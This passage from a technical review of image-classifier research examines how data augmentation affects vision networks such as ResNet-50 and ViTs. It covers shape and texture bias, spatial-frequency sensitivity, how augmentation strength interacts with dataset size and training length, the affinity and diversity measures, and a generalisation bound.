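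Kim and colleagues give the best comparison of whole augmentation recipes, though only for ResNet-50. Recipes A1, A2 and B come from a 2021 set of updated training procedures for that network. All the networks were trained only on ImageNet-1k.

| Training | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Cue-conflict shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| A1: RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix; 600 epochs | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
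| A2: RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix; 300 epochs | 0.75 | 0.69 | 19% |
| B: RandAugment, Mixup, random erasing; 600 epochs | 0.84 | 0.60 | 20% |
| AugMix | 0.73 | 0.53 | 32% |

The cue-conflict score hardly changes between plain training and A1, while sensitivity to pure shape rises by half and sensitivity to pure texture also rises. These recipes seem to make the network better at recognising both cues without changing which one it favours when they conflict. AugMix does change which cue the network favours, as did colour distortion, blur and noise in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. If the pattern carries over to ViTs, DeiT III's greyscale and blur would raise the cue-conflict score more than DeiT's RandAugment does, but Kim and colleagues didn't test a DeiT III model.

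The gains in shape sensitivity should be interpreted with caution. A1 and A2 use the same list of augmentations but differ by 0.08, so training length, weight decay and label smoothing account for a noticeable part of the score. The test pictures are also white lines on black, which are very different from photographs. RandAugment produces negatives and posterised pictures, and a network trained on these unusual images may handle line drawings better for that reason alone. Texture sensitivity also rises, on pictures that are unusual in a different way, and this fits that explanation as well as it fits better recognition of shape.

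The table also weakens the idea that ViTs inherently rely on shape. Kim and colleagues measured a shape sensitivity of 0.72 for ViT-B and 0.75 for ViT-S, both trained with mixing augmentations on ImageNet-1k. Both scores are well above that of the plain ResNet-50 but below that of the same ResNet-50 trained with recipe A1. Kim and colleagues advise against comparing families because their training recipes differ, and here the recipe affects shape sensitivity more than the architecture does.

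### Retained accuracy, and how each network was pretrained

Burgert and colleagues' suppression results appear to improve steadily from plain ResNet-50 to DeiT. This may not be due to augmentation alone, because the networks differ in many other ways. They trained the plain ResNet-50 themselves and took all the others pretrained from the timm library. The table combines their results with the training recipes they list. Each score is the share of original accuracy that remains after suppression.

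| Network | Pretraining | Augmentation beyond crop and flip | Local shape damaged | Texture suppressed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain | none | none | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern | none | RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix, erasing | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| MobileNetV3 | none | RandAugment, Mixup, erasing | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | JFT-300M | AutoAugment, Mixup | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
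| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix, erasing | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| DeiT-B | none | RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix, erasing | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| People | – | – | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The two ResNet-50s are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and neither was pretrained. Under local shape damage, retained accuracy was 0.28 for the plain network and 0.62 for the one trained with the modern recipe. The modern recipe also used 600 epochs instead of 100 and a different optimiser and loss, so augmentation probably contributed to the gain, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The plain network's crops were also milder than usual, covering at least 30% of the image.

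ViT-B and DeiT-B also share an architecture, but only the ViT was pretrained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k. Burgert and colleagues list the same augmentations at the same strengths for both. If the list is right, augmentation can't explain why DeiT scores 0.73 and the ViT 0.64. If it is wrong, the networks differ in both pretraining and augmentation, and the gap can't be attributed to either alone. The list could well be wrong, because the original ViT recipe used none of these augmentations, and Burgert and colleagues had to piece the recipes together from papers, model cards and code, since the library doesn't document them in one place.

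Networks trained with more augmentation are not always more robust to local shape damage. The clearest example is MobileNetV3, which trained with RandAugment, Mixup and random erasing but lost more accuracy than the plain ResNet-50. EfficientNet-B5 did no better, even with 300 million extra training images. Neither recipe includes CutMix. Among all twelve networks, those whose listed recipe includes CutMix kept at least 0.44 of their accuracy, while the rest kept at most 0.42. This fits the suspicion that CutMix prepares a network for shuffled images. But apart from the plain ResNet-50, the networks without CutMix come from a closely related group of efficient convolutional designs, so the architecture could also be responsible.

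The scores also depend on the scoring rule. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right broad category a probability above 0.5. Mixup and CutMix train networks to be less confident, so this rule may understate how well those networks perform. When the highest-scoring category counted as the answer instead, local shape scores rose to 0.36 for the plain ResNet-50, to 0.67 for the modern one and from 0.65 to 0.75 for ConvNeXtV2. The order of these three stayed the same, but ConvNeXtV2's increase of 0.10 is larger than the gap between the ViT and DeiT.

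Training data can change which features a network relies on, even when the augmentation stays fixed. In a separate experiment, Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical pictures, satellite pictures and everyday photographs, using only crops and flips. The networks trained on medical pictures depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite pictures depended more on texture. An augmentation recipe that reduces the use of colour on ImageNet may therefore have a different effect on a dataset where the diagnosis depends on colour.

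### Coarse and fine detail

Spatial frequency is easier to define precisely than shape or texture. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, and a pattern's frequency is the number of times it repeats across the picture, counted in cycles. Low frequencies, which have few, broad stripes, hold the overall layout and gradual changes of tone. A photograph of a goldfinch reduced to its low frequencies looks out of focus, with a yellow blob for the body and a dark smudge for the wing. High frequencies, which have many narrow stripes, hold fine detail and sharp transitions. Reduced to those, the photograph looks like a faint drawing on a flat background, with thin outlines, feather barbs and twigs but little of the yellow. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a pattern with 14 cycles repeats every 16 pixels, the width of a ViT-B/16 patch.

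Shape and texture can both appear at low and high spatial frequencies, so frequency doesn't cleanly separate them. An outline is blurry at low frequencies and crisp at high ones. Fur is high-frequency texture, while the stripes of a zebra that fills the frame are mostly low-frequency.

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, used a Fourier transform to remove either the high or the low spatial frequencies from ImageNet validation images, and measured accuracy at a range of cut-offs. On intact images, a ViT-B scored 82.0%, against 79.8% for ResNet-50 and 81.6% for ResNet-101. It also beat both ResNets when only low frequencies remained, but lost to both when only high frequencies remained, although all three models had trained with the same augmentations. One reason may be that attention averages over patches, which smooths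 out fine differences.

They then trained ViT-B on ImageNet-1k in four ways, once plainly and once with each of three augmentations.

| Training | Accuracy, intact pictures | Rank on low frequencies | Rank on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.7% | – | – |
| RandAugment | 78.8% | third | first |
| Mixup | 79.9% | second | second |
| CutMix | 80.8% | first | third |

The ranks compare only the three augmented networks. Their order on low frequencies matches their order on intact pictures and may just reflect it, since a more accurate network will tend to do better on mildly blurred pictures too. The reversal on high frequencies is more informative, because general accuracy can't explain why the network that is least accurate on intact pictures does best there.

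Bai and colleagues suggest that RandAugment forces the network to attend to fine detail, while CutMix, which replaces a region of the image, teaches it to use global context. The first explanation is plausible because most of RandAugment's colour and tone operations change brightness or hue over large areas but leave edges in place. When a goldfinch is turned into a nearly complete negative, for example, its colours are wrong but its outlines are intact, so outlines become the dependable cue. The CutMix explanation fits less well with the finding that CutMix gives small ViTs very local attention heads. The two don't contradict each other, though, because a head that attends only to its own patch can still pass on the patch's average colour, which is low-frequency information.

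This test has a similar limitation to the suppression test. It measures what a network can do with only coarse or only fine detail, in pictures unlike any photograph, and training on RandAugment's unusual pictures may help with unusual test pictures in general. But if that were the main effect, RandAugment should also have done best on low frequencies, at least under severe filtering, and it came last of the three.

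Disturbing a feature in training does not always teach a network to ignore it. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues trained ViT-B against small adversarial perturbations restricted to one band of frequencies. Perturbing the low frequencies barely changed accuracy (81.9%, against a baseline of 82.0%). Perturbing the high frequencies raised accuracy to 83.0% and made the network better at classifying pictures from their high frequencies alone. The perturbations were at most 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, so the fine detail was still there to learn from. Blur erases that detail, so 3-Augment's blur may well reduce a ViT's use of high frequencies, but Bai and colleagues didn't include it.

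Pretraining can also affect the results of this test. A ViT-B pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection reached 84.5% and used high frequencies better than the plainly trained one. A network pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images also used them better. If a downloaded ViT scores well on fine detail, the cause could be its pretraining data, RandAugment, or both.

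## How augmentation strength affects accuracy

How strongly a training recipe augments images can affect accuracy more than which augmentations it uses. When Chou trained ViT-S/16 on ImageNet-1k for 30 epochs and varied only the smallest allowed crop, accuracy changed by 2.6 points. By comparison, replacing RandAugment with 3-Augment in the DeiT III recipe changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

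### What "strength" covers

Several separate settings can make a regime stronger.

| Setting | Value in DeiT | Effect of making it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 9 | each changed picture ends up further from the original |
| Probability | 1/2 per drawn operation | fewer pictures stay unchanged |
| Number of operations | 2 | changes pile up on one picture, in more combinations |
| Smallest crop area | 8% | a lower limit adds tiny crops |
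| Mixing parameter α | 0.8 (Mixup), 1.0 (CutMix) | the two pictures more often have nearly equal shares |

Augmentation settings change pictures in different ways. Rotating pictures by 27 degrees instead of 10 moves the rotated ones further from the originals but doesn't change the share left unrotated. Raising the probability of rotation reduces that share without changing how far the rotated pictures are from the originals. Lowering the minimum crop area from 25% to 5% of the picture mostly affects the smallest crops. The average crop shrinks only from 62.5% to 52.5% of the picture, but the smallest twentieth of crops go from covering less than 29% to covering less than 10%.

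### Affinity and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, proposed two measures that apply to all of these settings. Take a network $m$ trained on clean pictures, and let $\mathcal{A}(m, D)$ be its accuracy on a set $D$. Affinity compares its accuracy on the validation set $D_{\text{val}}$ with its accuracy on an augmented copy $D'_{\text{val}}$:

$$\text{affinity} = \mathcal{A}(m, D'_{\text{val}}) - \mathcal{A}(m, D_{\text{val}}).$$

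An affinity of zero means that augmentation does not disturb the clean network, and a large negative value means that the augmented pictures are far from what it learned. Diversity is the final training loss of a second network, one trained with the augmentation:

$$\text{diversity} = \mathbb{E}_{D'_{\text{train}}}\left[L_{\text{train}}\right].$$

The reasoning is that more varied training pictures are harder to fit. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also find that the entropy of a picture's possible augmented versions, which can be computed without training a model, correlates well with the loss.

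Suppose the clean network classifies 90% of the original pictures correctly but only 40% after a rotation of exactly 60 degrees, to the left or to the right at random. If the augmentation rotates each picture with probability $p$, affinity is $-50p$ points. Each picture then has an upright version with probability $1-p$ and two tilted versions with probability $p/2$ each, so the entropy is

$$H = -(1-p)\ln(1-p) - p\ln\frac{p}{2}.$$

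| Probability of rotating | Affinity (points) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5 | 0.39 |
| 50% | −25 | 1.04 |
| 67% | −33 | 1.10 |
| 90% | −45 | 0.95 |
| 100% | −50 | 0.69 |

Rotating images more often increases variety but lowers affinity until the probability of rotation reaches two-thirds. Beyond that, both fall. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues varied this probability from 10% to 90% on CIFAR-10, using a small Wide-ResNet. Affinity fell linearly, as it must mathematically, and test accuracy peaked at an intermediate probability.

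They then measured 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, using ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Neither affinity nor diversity alone predicted accuracy. Among augmentations of similar diversity, those with higher affinity did better, and among those of similar affinity, the more diverse ones usually did better. An augmentation with low affinity could still improve accuracy. For example, rotating half of the CIFAR-10 pictures by 45 degrees had an affinity below −15 points, but it raised accuracy by more than two points over the clean baseline of 89.7%.

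Diversity is the weaker of the two measures. Computing it takes a complete training run, so it can't replace one, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues offer it as a tool for understanding. It is also hard to interpret for methods that mix images. Mixup's blended labels keep its loss above zero even for a perfect network, so part of its apparent diversity is only the uncertainty in those labels. Blanking out every picture would also give a high training loss, and only the affinity score would reveal the problem.

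Accuracy rises and then falls as augmentation gets stronger. A reasonable explanation is that weak augmentation adds few new pictures, while very strong augmentation adds many, but they teach the network little about the test set. *Self-Supervised Visual On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the same pattern outside classification, for every family of augmentation, when a vision-language model is trained with itself as the teacher.

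### More data

In the DeiT III experiments, the best augmentation strength depended on the size of the dataset. On ImageNet-1k, ViT-S lost 0.9 points of accuracy without random resized crop. On ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times larger, simple random crop worked better. The table gives accuracy on the ImageNet-1k validation set after pretraining on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuning. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

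| Pretraining on ImageNet-21k | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resized crop, Mixup, RandAugment | 81.6% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| Simple random crop instead | 82.1% | 84.8% | 86.3% |
| + LayerScale | 82.4% | 85.0% | 86.4% |
| Mixup removed | 82.3% | 85.1% | 86.5% |
| 3-Augment instead of RandAugment | 82.6% | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| 240 epochs instead of 90 | 83.1% | 85.7% | 87.0% |

ViT-B gained 0.2 points from the gentler crop, which is not convincing by itself because each row is a single run and the standard deviation between runs is about 0.1. But all three sizes gained, by a third of a point on average, and they also gained on ImageNet-V2. ViT-S gained the most, half a point, although the same change had hurt it on ImageNet-1k. This fits Touvron and colleagues' reasoning that training on a larger dataset requires less protection against overfitting and benefits more from crops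 that still contain the object. Removing Mixup changed accuracy by only 0.1 points at every size, so Mixup neither helped nor hurt on this much data.

In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) tested the trade-off between augmentation and data more systematically. They defined seven levels of augmentation, from only crops and flips to two RandAugment operations at magnitude 20 with Mixup at $\alpha = 0.8$. They combined each level with two values of weight decay, with and without dropout and stochastic depth, for a total of 28 recipes. They used these recipes to train ViTs with 6 million to 307 million parameters and some hybrids that begin with convolutional layers. Their RandAugment magnitudes are not comparable with DeiT's 9, because they used the original TensorFlow version rather than timm's.

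When training on ImageNet-1k for 300 epochs, every kind of augmentation or regularisation improved accuracy. When training on ImageNet-21k for 30 epochs, which takes roughly the same compute, almost all of it lowered accuracy, except in the largest models. With good augmentation and regularisation, a network trained on ImageNet-1k reached about the same accuracy as it did with plain training on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times more data. Reaching a given accuracy took about the same compute either way.

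The equivalence also holds only for accuracy on ImageNet-1k. When Steiner and colleagues transferred networks to the 19 tasks of VTAB, those pretrained on ImageNet-21k did significantly better than those pretrained on ImageNet-1k with equal compute. On a small dataset of about 3,000 pet photographs, the ViTs they trained from scratch remained far less accurate than pretrained ones, regardless of tuning or training time.

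### How many pictures an augmentation is worth

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, turned the comparison into an exchange rate. They trained ResNet-18 on subsets of CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, with and without augmentation. A curve of the form $f(x) = ax^{-c} + b$ fitted accuracy against the number of pictures $x$ closely. If $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the curve without augmentation and $f_{\text{aug}}$ the curve with it, the augmentation is worth

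$$v(x) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\bigl(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\bigr) - x$$

extra pictures. At 50,000 pictures, TrivialAugment was worth about 100,000 more. A network without augmentation would need 150,000 pictures to match it.

TrivialAugment's value then fell quickly as the dataset grew. Horizontal flips were worth much less at the start but kept some value up to about 350,000 pictures, a figure that comes from the fitted curve because CINIC-10 has only roughly 200,000. Geiping and colleagues explain the difference with the same two ideas as before, which they call consistency and diversity. Unlike flipped photographs, TrivialAugment's pictures often don't look like ordinary photographs, and they hurt accuracy once there are enough real ones.

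Accuracy fell when Geiping and colleagues replaced each picture with one fixed TrivialAugment version, but two or four fixed versions per picture brought large gains. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues similarly found that applying an augmentation once to the whole training set and then freezing the result almost always did worse than no augmentation. The benefit therefore comes from training on several versions of each picture, and the altered versions on their own are slightly worse training material than the originals.

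The number of extra training images that augmentation can replace also depends on the test set. On CIFAR-10-C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, strong augmentation improved accuracy more than any number of extra clean images did. A dataset can be large enough that strong augmentation no longer improves accuracy on ordinary images, but still lack the variety needed for corrupted ones.

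Geiping and colleagues also tested whether invariance explains the gains from flips by comparing flip augmentation with three versions of ResNet-18 that have exact flip invariance built in. Augmentation helped more on small and medium datasets, which suggests that invariance isn't the whole benefit. The two gains also changed in opposite directions as the amount of data grew. They attribute part of the difference to the randomness that augmentation adds to training, which steers networks towards flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss.

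The study has little evidence on transformers. Swin gained notably little from augmentation, which the study attributes to Swin's many built-in features for vision. A plain ViT lacks those features, so it may behave more like the study's ConvMixer, a much simpler convolutional design that gained a lot.

### Larger networks

Wider versions of ResNet-18 gained more from TrivialAugment in the same experiments. Steiner and colleagues found a similar pattern in ViTs. When they extended training on ImageNet-21k from 30 to 300 epochs, augmentation helped more of the models but still hurt the smaller ones. Augmentation also helped in many more cases than dropout and stochastic depth did.

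A small network may not have the capacity to memorise 14 million pictures, so extra variety only makes its task harder. This fits the mixing experiments of Bassam and colleagues, in which the smallest ViT did better with single-image augmentation and the largest with CutMix.

Even DeiT III's augmentation can be too weak for a very large network. Touvron and colleagues trained ViT-H on ImageNet-1k at several resolutions and then fine-tuned it briefly at 224 pixels.

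| Training resolution | 400 epochs | 800 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 126 pixels | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| 154 pixels | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| 182 pixels | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| 224 pixels | 84.8% | 84.6% |

At full resolution, doubling the training time lowered accuracy slightly, including a drop from 75.3% to 74.9% on ImageNet-V2. At 126 pixels, it raised accuracy. Touvron and colleagues describe low resolution as a regulariser because their training curves show less overfitting with it. A 126-pixel image gives ViT-H 81 patches instead of 256, so there is less detail to memorise. Low resolution isn't usually counted as augmentation, but here it has an effect similar to stronger augmentation.

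### Longer training

Chou's study varies the training length. It covers 522 ViT-S/16 models trained on ImageNet-1k, all with RandAugment and weak Mixup ($\alpha = 0.2$). The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs for four minimum crop areas, using PyTorch's random resized crop.

| Epochs | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67.08% | 67.35% | 68.26% | 69.67% |
| 60 | 74.35% | 74.77% | 74.86% | 75.55% |
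| 90 | 76.81% | 76.92% | 77.21% | 77.16% |
| 150 | 78.58% | 78.64% | 78.75% | 78.43% |
| 300 | 79.80% | 79.73% | 79.62% | 78.86% |

The best limit falls from 25% or higher at 30 epochs to 5% or lower at 300. At 300 epochs, the three smallest limits differ only within the noise, but the 25% limit is clearly worse. DeiT's default of 8% is therefore a safe choice for its 300 epochs but would be a poor one for a 30-epoch run. The earlier crop-size sweep on ResNet-18 used 150 epochs throughout, so it could not show this effect of training length.

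Together with Steiner's results, this suggests that the best strength depends partly on how many times the network is trained on each photograph. Thirty epochs favoured weak augmentation on both ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k, although training on ImageNet-21k took ten times as many steps. Chou suggests that strong augmentation delays memorisation, and that the best strength delays it until the end of training, since any further delay would leave the network underfitted. The study didn't measure memorisation, so this is a conjecture. Repetition can't be the only factor either, because augmentation still hurt small ViTs after 300 epochs on ImageNet-21k.

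Chou also looked for the feature of the crop distribution that sets its strength, and average area is a bad candidate. One variant kept the 25% lower limit but drew most crops near it, which lowered the average from 62.5% to about 44%. After 300 epochs its accuracy was 78.85%, the same as with the ordinary 25% limit. A uniform distribution starting at 2.5% has a larger average, 51%, yet reached 79.80%. A small number of much smaller crops helped, but more crops of a size the network already received did not.

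The proposed measure of crop strength is the fifth percentile, the area below which 5% of crops fall. Chou built smoother distributions, called Beta crop, whose fifth percentiles match those of the six ordinary limits. Beta crop equalled or beat the ordinary crop in most settings, and lost less accuracy when the strength didn't suit the training length.

This measure is useful but incomplete. TensorFlow's version of random resized crop picks the crop's height uniformly instead of its area, which makes small crops more common. With a minimum crop area of 5%, its average crop covers about 42% of the picture, against 52.5% in PyTorch, if the picture's shape doesn't restrict the crops. In Chou's tests, the TensorFlow version scored 65.55% after 30 epochs and the PyTorch version 67.35%, and after 300 epochs they were level. Some of the gap at 30 epochs comes from the difference in strength. But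 the TensorFlow crop still did worse at most training lengths when Chou compared the two at equal fifth percentiles, so the rest of the distribution also matters.

Chou repeated part of the study with another optimiser, Scion, and again found that short runs favour larger crops. All the models were ViT-S on ImageNet-1k, so the best crop limits for ViT-B or ViT-L could be quite different. With longer training, the image regions that most affected the model's answer became more concentrated, whatever the crop distribution. Crop strength had no visible effect on this concentration, though it changed accuracy a good deal.

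### Finishing on cleaner pictures

Training on augmented images and testing on clean ones creates a mismatch that grows with augmentation strength. He, Xie and colleagues (2019) measured this mismatch in *Data Augmentation Revisited*, using PreActResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. They trained it for 400 epochs with a heavy augmentation on top of crops and flips, then for 50 more epochs at a low learning rate with only the crops and flips. The two loss columns show the losses at the end of the first 400 epochs.

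| Heavy augmentation | Loss on augmented training pictures | Loss on clean training pictures | Test accuracy after stage one | Test accuracy after stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 1.356 | 0.098 | 78.95% | 80.85% |
| CutMix | 0.785 | 0.014 | 79.75% | 80.46% |
| AutoAugment | 0.245 | 0.0009 | 79.33% | 80.09% |

With crops and flips alone, the losses were 0.003 and 0.001. Mixup's loss on augmented pictures was much larger, though about 0.5 of it comes from the blended labels, which no network could remove. Finishing training without Mixup brought the largest gain, consistent with the size of its mismatch.

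AutoAugment needs another explanation, because its loss on clean training images was already tiny. He et al. distinguish major features, which nearly determine the label, from minor features, which carry little information about it. Heavy augmentation scrambles the minor features, so training pushes their weights towards zero. A few final epochs on clean images let the network use them again. If this is right, some of the invariance that augmentation produces lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, and those final epochs can recover the lost accuracy.

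On ImageNet the gains were smaller. A final stage of 20 extra epochs without Mixup raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.47% to 77.69% at $\alpha = 0.2$, and from 77.26% to 77.65% at $\alpha = 0.5$. The final accuracies were almost equal, so this stage also made the choice of strength less critical. The effect on object detection was much larger. A detector built on the Mixup-trained ResNet-50 scored 67.4 on the Pascal VOC benchmark, compared with 72.0 for one built on a network trained without Mixup. Adding the final stage raised the score to 73.3. He and colleagues suspect that heavy augmentation made the network discard information about location, which matters much more for detection than for classification.

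The last few epochs aren't always the best time to stop augmenting. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tried stopping at many different points on CIFAR-10. Turning every training picture upside down for the whole run lowered test accuracy by almost 50%, but doing it only for the first third of training raised accuracy above the clean baseline. Switching to upright pictures removed the mismatch with the test set and also gave the network a second version of each training picture.

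Both studies used convolutional networks, so the gain for a ViT is uncertain. It could well be larger for DeiT, which is never trained on unmixed photographs.

### A theoretical bound on the trade-off

*The geometry of invariant learning* gives the trade-off between variety and mismatch a mathematical form. It concerns the generalisation gap, defined as the expected loss on clean test pictures minus the loss on the augmented training pictures. Let $S$ be the $m$ training pictures, $E$ the $n$ random transformations applied to each, and $W$ the trained weights. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of clean pictures and $\mathcal{D}'$ for the distribution of augmented ones. The main theorem states that the size of the gap is at most

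$$R\left(\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{D}\,\|\,\mathcal{D}')} + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}\, I(S;W)} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}\, I_i(E;W)}\right).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $I_i$ is its value given picture $i$. The first term is the mismatch between clean and augmented pictures. The second is large when the weights depend on the particular training pictures, as they do after memorisation. The third is large when the weights depend on which transformations were sampled. Stronger augmentation should shrink the second term and enlarge the other two.

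The proof assumes that the loss is sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a bell curve of width $R$. Any bounded loss qualifies, with $R$ equal to half its range, but ordinary cross-entropy has no upper bound.

The first term, the mismatch, doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. If the mutual information stays fixed, the second term falls as $m$ grows, so the mismatch makes up a larger share of the bound. This agrees with the finding that ImageNet-21k favours gentler crops. The first term can also greatly overstate the harm. Turning every training image grey would make it infinite, because the augmented data would never include a colour photograph. Yet if the greyscale row in the DeiT III ablation did come from all-grey training, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

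The paper works out one case exactly, in which a learner estimates the mean of normally distributed data after adding random noise to each point as augmentation. With 100 one-dimensional points, ten noisy copies of each, and noise as large as the spread of the data, the mismatch term rises from 0 to 0.44 (in units of $R$), while the memorisation term falls only from 0.1003 to 0.1002. Augmentation doesn't help in this case because averaging 100 points hardly overfits even without it.

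A corollary covers a finite set of networks and replaces the second term with $\sqrt{2\ln|\mathcal{W}|/m}$, where $|\mathcal{W}|$ is the number of networks. For a ViT-S with 22 million weights of 32 bits each, trained on ImageNet-1k, this term is about $28R$. If the loss has a fixed range, the gap can't exceed $2R$, so the corollary doesn't usefully limit the gap for networks of this size. The main theorem could be much tighter, but only if the mutual information is far smaller than this worst case.

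The paper's experiments use small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, with rotations and shifts of increasing size. The estimated bound followed the measured gap closely, and both rose steadily with augmentation strength. The mismatch term dominated the bound, while the two information terms stayed fairly stable. The paper's text describes a benefit from moderate augmentation, but the predicted benefit hardly appears in these measurements.

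However, a growing gap between training and test loss doesn't necessarily mean worse accuracy, because training loss is measured on augmented pictures and test loss on clean ones. He and colleagues point out that heavily augmented networks can end training with a higher loss on their training pictures than on the test set. The gap, test loss minus training loss, is then negative, and stronger augmentation can widen it while test accuracy improves.

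## When a learned invariance helps and when it harms

Ignoring a property of a picture can help a classifier only if the property doesn't distinguish the classes and does vary among the pictures the network will have to classify. For colour, the cost of ignoring it has an exact expression. Let $Y$ be the class, $C$ the colour and $S$ everything else in the picture. When the best possible classifier stops using colour, its average cross-entropy loss rises by

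$$I(Y;C\mid S) = H(Y\mid S) - H(Y\mid S,C),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the class. If colour adds no information beyond what the rest of the picture provides, ignoring it costs nothing. Whether ignoring it gains anything depends on the test pictures. A network that uses colour without needing it can fail when the colours change, and a network that ignores colour can't.

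A network that sorts objects in street photographs into cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians should benefit from training on grey copies. Colour carries little information about these classes and varies a lot, because cars come in every colour, street lamps tint the whole scene, and many cameras record grey infrared pictures at night. The same training would harm the network if it also had to tell a red traffic light from a green one. By day it could use the position of the lit lamp, but at night the lamp may be the only visible part. The effect of colour invariance therefore depends on the distinction, and a single street scene can contain some distinctions that it helps and others that it harms.

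Colour often helps distinguish flower species. Suppose two equally common species have the same outline, petal texture and brightness, but one is yellow and the other violet. A network that uses colour can identify both perfectly, but on greyscale copies it can only guess, with 50% accuracy and an average cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Colour also matters for skin lesions, because dermatologists treat a mix of colours within one mole as a warning sign of melanoma, and greyscale removes the reds and blues. But the tint of the whole photograph depends on the lamp and camera and varies between clinics, so applying a random tint during training would probably suit this task better than greyscale.

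Greyscale augmentation doesn't have to harm even a flower classifier. 3-Augment removes the colour from only a third of the images, so a ViT could still use petal colour in the rest.

A feature that varies between training and test images can also help to identify the class, so invariance to it can reduce accuracy. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained networks on Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from several hospitals, and tested them on images from a hospital absent from training. Colour jitter lowered accuracy even though staining differs between hospitals, presumably because colour also helps to identify the tissue. On two datasets of simple objects, where the test objects had new colours, colour jitter was essential.

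### The correlation between invariance and accuracy

A simpler rule would be that more invariance always means better generalisation. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, offer the broadest evidence for it. They took 150 ImageNet classifiers from the timm library, including convolutional networks, ViTs and networks built from fully connected layers. They turned each test picture by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, or made it grey, and compared each network's answers for the copy and the original. Their score, called effective invariance, is

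$$\mathrm{EI} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{\hat p\,\hat p_t} & \text{if both answers name the same class,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat p$ and $\hat p_t$ are the probabilities that the network gives to its top class for the original and for the copy. They averaged the score over all the test pictures.

The correlation between effective invariance to rotation and accuracy was about 0.9 or higher, both on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on shifted test sets. For greyscale, the correlation was 0.90 on the validation set, 0.87 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.94 on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Deng and colleagues point out that colours vary more in renditions, which would make invariance to colour more useful there. The higher correlation on ImageNet-R fits that explanation, although the three correlations differ only slightly.

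The rotation result is harder to explain this way. ImageNet's validation photographs are mostly upright, and accuracy was measured without rotating them, so tolerance of quarter turns can't have made the networks more accurate. Something else must raise both invariance and accuracy. One candidate is extra training data, which 50 of the 150 networks had. Deng and colleagues observe that networks with more data tend to be both more invariant and more accurate, and that more data seems more effective than augmentation. On two very hard test sets, where 83 of the networks scored below 20%, most of the networks trained on ImageNet alone were scattered at low accuracy, and the networks with extra data formed the clear trend.

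The score also depends on accuracy. If a network classifies a share $a$ of the originals and a share $b$ of the copies correctly, it must give the same answer to both versions of at least $a + b - 1$ of the pictures. With 90% and 85%, that is at least 75%. Higher accuracy therefore raises the minimum possible agreement, even if nothing in the network's training encouraged invariance.

The score also depends on confidence, which adds to the problem. The network that gives "goldfinch" 90% for the yellow bird and 60% for the grey one scores $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.6} = 0.73$. A network that gives "goldfinch" 60% for both, with identical probabilities for every other class, scores 0.60, although its output doesn't change. Deng and colleagues want this penalty because they don't count an unsure answer as strongly invariant. But accurate networks are often confident, and networks that rarely train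 on an unmixed picture may be less confident for reasons unrelated to invariance.

They also measured invariance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two sets of class probabilities. A smaller divergence means more invariance, so its correlation with accuracy should be negative. The correlation was −0.86 on the ImageNet validation set but ranged from −0.30 to +0.13 on three other test sets, while the correlation between effective invariance and accuracy stayed above 0.9 on all four. The divergence is an imperfect measure, because two low-confidence predictions can have similar probabilities but different top classes. Still, a relationship that mostly disappears under another reasonable measure of invariance is weak support for a general rule.

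The correlation is useful whatever its cause. Effective invariance can be measured without labels, so it can help rank networks, or estimate one network's accuracy, on an unlabelled dataset.

### Forty-eight versions of one network

Correlations across many architectures are hard to interpret. The main analysis in Gavrikov and Keuper's *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing 48 ResNet-50s, all trained without outside data. The networks differ only in their training methods, which include various augmentations, stylised images, adversarial training, contrastive pretraining and updated recipes.

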